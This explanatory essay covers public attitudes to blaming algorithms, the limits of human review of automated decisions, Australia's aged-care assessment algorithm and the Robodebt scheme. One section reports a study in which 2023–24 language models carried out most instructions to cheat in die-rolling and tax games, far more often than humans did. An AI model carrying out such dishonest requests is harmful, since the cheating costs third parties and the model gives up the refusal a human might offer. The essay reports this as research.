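The effect has held up fairly well in the group's own replications, which also covered race and age. The gaps ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations, and the smallest is probably the best estimate because it came from by far the largest sample, 1,503 people in the UK. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap.

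The evidence that the company itself benefits is weaker. In one study, participants rated their outrage at the company twice. Before they heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened with an algorithm than at one that used a human (24 against 11). Afterwards the ratings were 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human, which was not a significant difference. Outrage had risen less at the company with the algorithm, but it did not end up lower. In another study, participants judged two companies side by side and were slightly less negative about the one whose algorithm had discriminated (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm had favoured women.

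The group also asked 225 men to rate a company's legal liability. They rated it at 49 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a human had. The researchers had told the men that the claim required proof of intent, so some of them may have been applying the law as described rather than holding the company less accountable for an algorithm.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, directly contradicts the previous finding. It reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the contradiction.

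### Judges, reviewers and other humans with the last word

Ruth's reviewer is more like a person who takes advice from software than like a hiring algorithm. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each, for *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, whether as advisers or as decision-makers.

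*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two survey experiments on representative American samples in which a judge either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Blame did not generally shift in either case, and advice from an algorithm had no significantly different effect from advice from other sources. These results count against both simple predictions about the reviewer.

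Other results are mixed. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites some experiments in which people faulted a human who monitored an AI system less than a human who worked alone, the opposite of what Elish would predict. An experiment on shared driving by Awad and colleagues supports her, since participants blamed the automated driver less when both drivers made mistakes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a human and an AI system. Its results fit earlier findings that people see whoever carries out an action as more of a cause, and that they blame a system less than a human for the same decision. By these findings, people would see Ruth's reviewer as more of a cause because he stopped the payment, and would blame him more than they would blame a system because he is human.

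People sometimes blame the system itself, and a court then has to reassign that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories in which generative AI had contributed to harm. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user who instructed the system, the deployer (the company running it) and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

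One juror, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The juror then removed the system's share and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. The deployer's share fell to 30%, although it would have risen to 55% if the deployer had absorbed the system's share. Where courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover at most $75,000 after this change, instead of $90,000.

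About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed it, some of its share of the blame later moved to the victim or the user. This count includes jurors who scaled up everyone's blame in proportion. A stricter measure that excludes proportional increases found a shift in 26 of 95 judgments. Even that figure is worrying for claimants, because an agency that persuades people to blame its software may eventually persuade some of them to blame Ruth for declaring her hours confusingly.

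Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* that people will punish a machine for wrongdoing but feel less of a sense of justice afterwards than when they punish a human.

### Punishing people who delegate

Most of these studies ask people what they think, but Feier and colleagues let participants adjust each other's pay. The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was a fellow participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Recipients could add up to €4 to the chooser's pay or subtract up to €4 from it.

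| Who failed | Average change in pay | If the chooser's own work had failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | +€0.83 | +€0.73 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | +€1.30 | +€0.85 | 0.04 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment by delegating to machines, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On average, recipients paid a reward even after a failure, so the "lower punishment" was actually a larger reward. They also tested each group separately and did not test whether the 44-cent advantage from using a machine was reliably larger than the 10-cent advantage from using a person. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so chance could easily explain the difference.

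Participants were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (about 56%) than to a person (46%). They delegated mostly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Managers might also behave worse if software lets them avoid feeling responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first two main studies, 597 and 801 participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

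| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Program following rules | Wrote down what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset | about 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so this measure may exaggerate the last drop. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to specify how. A deputy director who would never write a rule to stop honest claimants' payments might still tell a vendor to maximise savings and ask few questions about the method. This is an analogy from a game worth at most 60 cents, and the researchers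 asked about moral emotions but could not clearly establish what participants felt.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. They asked humans and models to cheat about equally often with the die, but asked models slightly more often in a tax game. The larger difference was in compliance. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the four language models carried out about 95% with the die and 60% in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. But Ruth's agency uses a scoring model, which cannot refuse anything, so an institution that replaces clerks with such a model loses people who might have objected.

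### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what participants assume about the people behind the software. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the hiring algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. Their outrage was about as high as outrage at a human discriminator (5.8 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), but it fell to 5.0 when the company was known for treating women well. Most vignettes don't name anyone who chose the system. If a story about Ruth mentioned a deputy director who had seen the error rate and approved the model anyway, readers might well blame the deputy director as much as they would blame a careless clerk.

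A person's power to override the system may matter as much. The hiring committee in Bigman's studies never saw the women the algorithm had rejected, but the judge could ignore the advice and the Uber driver could brake. Observers may reasonably blame someone more when he could have stepped in, but they can also overestimate what he could have done, as Elish thinks they did at Three Mile Island. A good test would keep the story the same and vary only what the reviewer could do and how long he had, such as four minutes or an hour.

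The kind of mistake probably matters too. Discrimination makes people ask about motives, which a machine seems not to have, while a wrong answer to a puzzle doesn't. Ruth's false flag looks like a technical error at first, but once she learns that the model picks out people with irregular shifts, it may look like prejudice against warehouse workers.

Real cases differ from these stories in ways that could change the results. Participants learn in a sentence or two what the software did and that it caused the harm, whereas the Home Office's visa applicants did not know for years that it was using a tool. Participants also judge once, within minutes, while public blame can shift as journalists, lawyers and auditors find new documents, much as it shifted to the manufacturer of the Therac-25. Participants are usually onlookers, too, and the people harmed may be less forgiving of software than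 these experiments suggest. In the UK replication, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, but among women the gap was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

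## Can human review catch the errors?

Ruth's agency was already paying a reviewer to prevent errors like her stopped payment. Many laws and official guidelines rely on the same precaution, allowing an institution to use software for serious decisions as long as a person can change the result. How well this protects people depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how often they overturn correct results.

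### What four minutes can do

Suppose the agency's reviewers clear 40% of the 49,500 false flags. That spares 19,800 honest claimants, but the agency still wrongly stops 29,700 payments. Even if reviewers never clear a fraudulent claim by mistake, 79% of the people whose payments are stopped are honest. Reviewers would have to clear 84% of the false flags for half of the stops to be correct. They cannot catch the 2,000 fraudulent claims that the system missed, because those files never reach them.

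The number of false flags reviewers clear depends partly on how much time they have. Suppose they can clear 40% within four minutes, using records already on their screens. Another 35%, including Ruth's, take up to 20 minutes because someone has to call an employer. A further 15% take up to an hour, and the last 10% stay unresolved until the claimant appeals. These proportions are made up, but any real caseload has both quick and slow files.

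| Minutes for every file | False flags cleared | Honest people still stopped | Staff hours for 57,500 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 29,700 | 3,833 |
| 20 | 75% | 12,375 | 19,167 |
| 60 | 90% | 4,950 | 57,500 |

Giving every file the same number of minutes wastes reviewers' time. If reviewers gave every file four minutes and continued only with those they had not cleared, they would reach 90% in about 27,500 hours, less than half of what the last row requires. At £30 an hour, this would cost about £710,000 more than the four-minute review, but it would spare another 24,750 people a loss of £100 each, or nearly £2.5 million in total. The agency pays for the extra hours while the claimants get the benefit, so managers who look only at their own budget will probably keep the four-minute review.

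Managers can also shorten the review without meaning to. If the deputy director loosened the threshold until the number of flags doubled, the same staff would have two minutes for each file.

### Green's two objections

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about human oversight. He sorted them by what they ask for:

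- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many of these laws also let a person ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Ten of these concern American tools that score risk in criminal justice or child welfare. The developer of COMPAS, for instance, wanted staff to override its score where their professional judgment differed.
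- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. They broadly want reviewers who can disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An institution can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can wait, and the review comes after the decision has harmed them. Discretion does not help much if people use it badly, and Green cites several experiments in which participants rejected good advice and followed bad advice.

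He also doubts that "meaningful" human input would help. Judges can already override risk scores, and they often do so to detain people the tool would release. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and in one experiment trust rose even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green traces these failures to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An institution buys a system because it does a task better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the system's work, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

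This is a strong argument about predictions, but it applies less well to facts. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a judge who disagrees with a risk score is setting one prediction against another. Ruth's reviewer can ask her employer for the shift rota, which shows whether she declared her hours correctly, so he doesn't need to be better than the model at recognising patterns of fraud. HMRC's payroll check worked this way.

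Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Green finds a similar contradiction in the Wisconsin judgment that allowed courts to use COMPAS. The court praised the scores for improving decisions. But it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence.

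Green also thinks human oversight moves blame down to the people who use the system, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. The same chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green regards him and the vendors as more responsible than the officers, since they chose to use such an inaccurate system. The officers could still have checked whether the photograph looked like the man they were arresting, so both groups seem to deserve blame.

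Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and produce evidence that any planned human review works. The agency would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

Requiring evidence that human review works is easy to defend. Ruth's agency could have given reviewers a few hundred old files with known answers, allowed four minutes for each, and counted how many false flags they cleared. Public approval protects people less reliably, because most voters will never be flagged. A majority might approve a system that stops 29,700 honest people's payments if they are told it will also catch fraud.

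### What people do with a score

Automation bias can lead people to overlook what a system missed and to accept what it got wrong. An official might ignore signs of fraud in a claim because the system didn't flag it. Green describes research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Ruth's reviewer could easily make a similar mistake, since he doesn't know how often the flags are wrong.

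People do not always defer more to a machine than to a person. In two experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). But in the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference to this pattern.

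A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but it also found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had exposed the Dutch authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, selective adherence might return as memory of the scandal fades, though the experiments did not test this directly.

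In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked American internet users to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Seeing the score raised their predictions of risk for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were not judges, and the short description they had of each defendant gave them little information with which to improve on the score.

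Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, using a score that estimates how likely a child is to be taken from home within two years. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with corrected ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

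The fault was an accident, not an experiment, so something else about those calls may have contributed. Still, the staff had heard what the caller said and could look at a family's records themselves. Green and Chen's participants mostly lacked such ways to notice a bad score.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw a pretrial risk score before deciding on bail in about 1,900 arrests. Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues reported in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

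A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the judge was right not to follow the score more closely. It found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them worse. A language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse, although newer models might not. Green also cites studies from other American courts in which judges' overrides did harm, so it is risky to generalise from either the internet users or this one county.

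### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Green opposes leaving the reviewers out, even though his evidence might seem to support it, because he does not want governments to depend on algorithms alone. Australia recently came close to depending on them alone when deciding how much help older people get at home.

An assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours if the case is complex, and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority for the Support at Home programme. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, the tool classifies people with a rules-based algorithm. These algorithms are not learned models like the ones Ruth's agency uses.

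Development of the tool began in 2020. The government tested it in 2022 with actors playing the older people, then collected 22,002 real assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department in charge commissioned the consultants Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Their review is included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

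Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Their review did not cover whether it would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run the system for a while before letting it determine funding. They also found that assessors had used some of the tool's questionnaires, such as those on incontinence and depression in old age, in under 3% of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

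Assessors could override the tool's result during the trials. Officials later told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told to expect an override, then lost it without any announcement when the programme began on 1 November 2025. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

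The department prepared talking points for calls with assessment organisations on the eve of the change. These said that a new edition of the manual had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm. Assessors could still do so to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, but they could no longer move somebody from, for example, level 3 of ongoing home support to level 4.

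At the Senate inquiry in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the official who signs off an assessment was for if she could not change the outcome. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, answered that this official decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports this exchange, and also reports that assessors can describe a person's circumstances in their own words but that the algorithm does not use these notes. The notes help only with the support plan, which the assessor writes after the algorithm has set the funding.

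The assessors have almost the opposite problem to Ruth's reviewer, who can restore her payment but has only four minutes and her file. An Australian assessor may have spent an afternoon watching someone struggle with the kettle in his kitchen, and still cannot correct his funding level. She can check that the form is right, but this does not help if it has no question about what she noticed. Some assessors may be tempted to adjust the answers until the level looks right, which would make the records less reliable.

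The department had reasons for wanting assessors to have less discretion. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs used to get very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they had approved up to 60% at that level. He also said that people had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds under the old programme, in some cases because assessors had given them more than they needed.

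These figures are good evidence that the old system was inconsistent, although some jurisdictions may also have had frailer applicants. They do not show that the algorithm sets the right levels, since a system that gave everybody level 3 would be perfectly consistent. Money is limited, so higher funding for one person may mean a longer wait for another. That explains why a government would want firm rules, but it would equally explain rules that give people too little.

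It is hard to tell from the available numbers how often the results are wrong. Between November and the April hearing, people requested about 800 internal reviews of decisions by assessment organisations. The department had completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or about 13%. That may be higher than the error rate across all decisions, because people who ask for a review are probably more likely than others to have a wrong result. It could also be too low if internal reviewers have to accept the algorithm's result too, because they could then correct a mistaken answer on the form but not a bad rule. Officials could not tell the senators how often the people who signed off assessments had challenged an outcome.

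Criticism grew during 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the factors often speeding up older people's decline. The Senate then passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the government voted against it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged care minister promised a mechanism of his own. But the government later moved to shut down debate on the bill, according to Aged Care Insite.

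The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The public also could not see how the tool turned answers into results, and the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

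The department defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Neither argument settles whether the results are accurate, and the investigation did not test them clinically or establish how often they were wrong. Its case for an override is therefore that there is no way to correct an error that an assessor can see, however many such errors there are.

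The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Whether the new route helps will depend largely on what counts as exceptional, because an algorithm can also be wrong about people in ordinary circumstances.

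Green's proposal would have required evidence before the government removed the override, and Taylor Fry's review did not supply it. The requirement for democratic approval is harder to apply. Parliament passed the Aged Care Act, which requires officials to follow prescribed rules when they classify people, but one of its two chambers later voted to restore the override. Legislators who approve a general framework may not realise how much it matters that an assessor cannot change a 3 to a 4.

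### What reviewers need

Reviewers need information that does not come from the score. The staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account, and Ruth's reviewer would need her rota. A second screen explaining why the model flagged her would be less useful, since it would only repeat that her hours changed three times. Asking reviewers to form a preliminary opinion before they see the system's recommendation can also help. Green considers this promising, though he doubts that better design can solve the whole problem.

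Reviewers need enough time to use the information and the authority to act on it. They also need the authority to find out more, for example by telephoning Ruth before stopping her payment.

Reviewers also need feedback. Ruth's reviewer never learns that she had declared everything correctly, so he will probably treat the next warehouse worker the same way. The agency could send him the outcome of every file he confirmed. Successful appeals alone would understate his errors, because many people who wrongly lose a payment never appeal, so someone would also have to recheck a random sample of the files.

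Finally, disagreeing with the system must not be harder for reviewers than agreeing with it. Ruth's reviewer has a quota and extra paperwork for overrides, so he will probably agree with the system when he is tired. Some American agencies also require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. The reviewer's agency could ask for one sentence of reasons whether he agrees or disagrees, and stop counting files per day.

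Rewarding reviewers for disagreeing with the system would also be a mistake. Some guidance on the GDPR treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. That makes sense at Ruth's agency, where six out of seven flags are false and a careful reviewer should override most of them. But if 99% of the flags were correct, the same reviewer would almost always agree, and a target for overrides would make him clear people who had committed fraud. Managers can learn more by mixing in files whose correct answers they already know and seeing which ones he gets right.

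### Does review bring bias back?

Human reviewers can still be prejudiced. Green cites evidence from several American courts that judges often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Introducing the scores widened the racial gap in pretrial detention because judges departed from them unevenly. The Australian department had similar concerns about assessors, though its figures were about places, not race.

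Suppose half of the agency's false flags fall on one ethnic group and half on another. If reviewers clear 50% of the false flags in the first group but only 30% in the second, they still clear 40% overall.

| | False flags | Cleared | Still stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 24,750 | 12,375 | 12,375 |
| Second group | 24,750 | 7,425 | 17,325 |
| Total | 49,500 | 19,800 | 29,700 |

Both groups do better than they would without review, but the reviewers have created an inequality that the system did not have. Removing the override would make the groups equal again by stopping payments to another 19,800 honest people. It would be better to find out why reviewers clear fewer people in the second group. The reviewers may be prejudiced, or the second group's employers may be harder to reach by telephone, in which case giving reviewers more time would reduce the gap.

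The agency can at least limit the harm a prejudiced reviewer does by letting reviewers remove flags but not add them. This works less well for home care, where raising one person's level may leave less money for somebody else. An assessor who favours articulate families would then harm people who do not argue. But Australia could have kept the override, required a short reason for each change and published how often assessors in each region used it. If assessors in one region raised far more people to the highest level than assessors elsewhere, a second assessor could visit some of those people to check their level.

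## Who answered for Australia's unlawful automated debts?

Ten years before Australia stopped aged-care assessors from overriding an algorithm, it began removing staff checks from a system that looked for overpaid benefits. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records and billed people for supposed overpayments. The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

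### How averaging created debts

A person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but employers only had to give the tax office an annual figure. The department divided each person's annual pay evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose that Nina earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

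| | Nina's real income | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$1,600 | A$800 |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$800 |
| Total for the year | A$20,800 | A$20,800 |
| Benefit lost per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$350 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$4,550 |

Averaging also understates her pay for the months she worked, but this does not cancel the error, because she claimed no benefits in those months. The method would have been accurate if she had earned A$800 every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year have often just lost a job or work irregular hours.

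The department could have seen this in its own data. About half of the tax records it received in 2016 included employment for only part of the year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a 2017 Senate inquiry.

### Who had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, when the two sets of records did not match, an officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer to find out when the person had earned the money. In 2009–10, these checks confirmed that the person had received the right benefit in about 25.5% of mismatches.

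By November 2016 the department had dropped the manual check. It sent people a letter directing them to a website, where they could confirm the annual figure or supply payslips or bank statements, in some cases going back to 2010. If they did not reply, or confirmed the annual total without giving a fortnightly breakdown, the department averaged their income. Nina could therefore have received a false debt by truthfully agreeing that she had earned A$20,800. Many people first heard of the problem when a debt notice arrived.

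Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, told senators that the department wanted to spare everyone from contacting employers. But someone still had to find the evidence, and recipients could not legally compel a former employer to produce it. The department could collect the debt by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds or recovering money from bank accounts.

Without the manual check, the department could go from pursuing about 20,000 cases a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week. If a quarter of those people had received the right benefit, as in 2009–10, the department was writing to between 2,500 and 5,000 people a week who owed nothing. The real share may have been different, since the department was now choosing far more cases.

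### The warnings

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, its lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Its policy staff added that debts calculated from averages might be wrong. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates the legal advice to November and reports that there is no evidence that Human Services received it at the time.

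Human Services learned of the objection soon afterwards. In February 2015 it sent ministers a brief that included Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved a version of the proposal that did not mention averaging. Officials had written in it that no legislation was needed and that the way they assessed income would not change.

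The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigates corruption in the federal public sector. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of what happened in those five weeks. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would be central. One of the officials who had thought the law needed changing had also moved back to his usual job before the submission went to Cabinet. The committee's members had little chance of noticing the omission, because they had 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone and usually worked from the finance department's summaries, paying little attention to the attachments.

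Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to raise a debt, and he made four more such rulings that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt counted 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts based on averaging and 114 in which it did. The commission found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those 114 cases.

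Human Services did not appeal against Carney's decisions and kept using the method for everyone else. An appeal would have moved a case from the tribunal's private first tier to a public one. The senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Even if each of the 545 decisions concerned a different person, the tribunal heard from only about 1 in 800 of the people affected.

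By early 2017 journalists and advocates were also criticising the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that January, and Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response to the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had intentionally misled him or tried to. In April he reported that the scheme complied with the law, as the departments had wanted, and it resumed. A finding that it was unlawful could have ended the scheme. His report did criticise the poor planning and lack of consultation.

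In August 2018 a private law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not allowed. Nobody had the advice finalised, and nobody acted on it. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

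### What each forum could do

Several forums had a chance to call the government to account, during the scheme or afterwards, but each had limits.

| Forum | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Cancel one person's debt | The department could ignore its reasoning in other cases |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and publish a report | He depended on the departments for evidence |
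| Federal Court | Declare a debt unlawful or award damages | Somebody had to sue |
| Royal Commission | Compel evidence and refer people to other bodies | It could not punish anybody |
| Public Service Commission | Investigate breaches of the code of conduct | It had little hold over officials who had left |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission | Make findings of corruption and refer people to prosecutors | Incompetence does not count as corruption |

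The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, after a change of governing party. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the copy of its introduction in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, naming them in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later cases.

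The Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. But it could not demote or fine people who had already left. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary declarations against former staff and to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads.

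The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided not to act on the six referrals. After complaints, an independent inspector found that the Commissioner had mishandled his conflict of interest with one of the six. A deputy commissioner then took over and heard 39 people in private, including the six. Her report, published in March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services; Annette Musolino, that department's chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official.

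Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face charges as a result of the investigation. The Commission had to establish corruption only on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission had also obtained key admissions that prosecutors cannot use in a criminal trial. The public had waited more than two and a half years for the finding of corruption. Because both officials had retired, making that finding public was nearly the only way left to hold them personally accountable.

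### Suing the government

Recipients started a class action in November 2019, arguing that the government had enriched itself unjustly and been negligent. The case settled in 2021 for about A$112 million, in addition to the refunds. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought senior officials and ministers should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

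The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them in 2024 to try to reopen the settlement. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that concerns deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach sets out four elements:

1. An act was invalid because it went beyond the official's legal power.
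2. A public officer did it while claiming to perform public duties.
3. The officer knew that the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The officer must also have intended harm, known that it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk of it.
4. The act caused the claimant damage.

Most of this would have been fairly easy to show for Robodebt. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averages alone, and people who paid them had lost money. The officials' state of mind would have been harder to show. An official who suspected that the scheme was unlawful and continued anyway might be liable, but one who carelessly assumed that it was lawful would not be, however much harm followed. The claim concerned five senior officials, including the head of Human Services and its chief lawyer.

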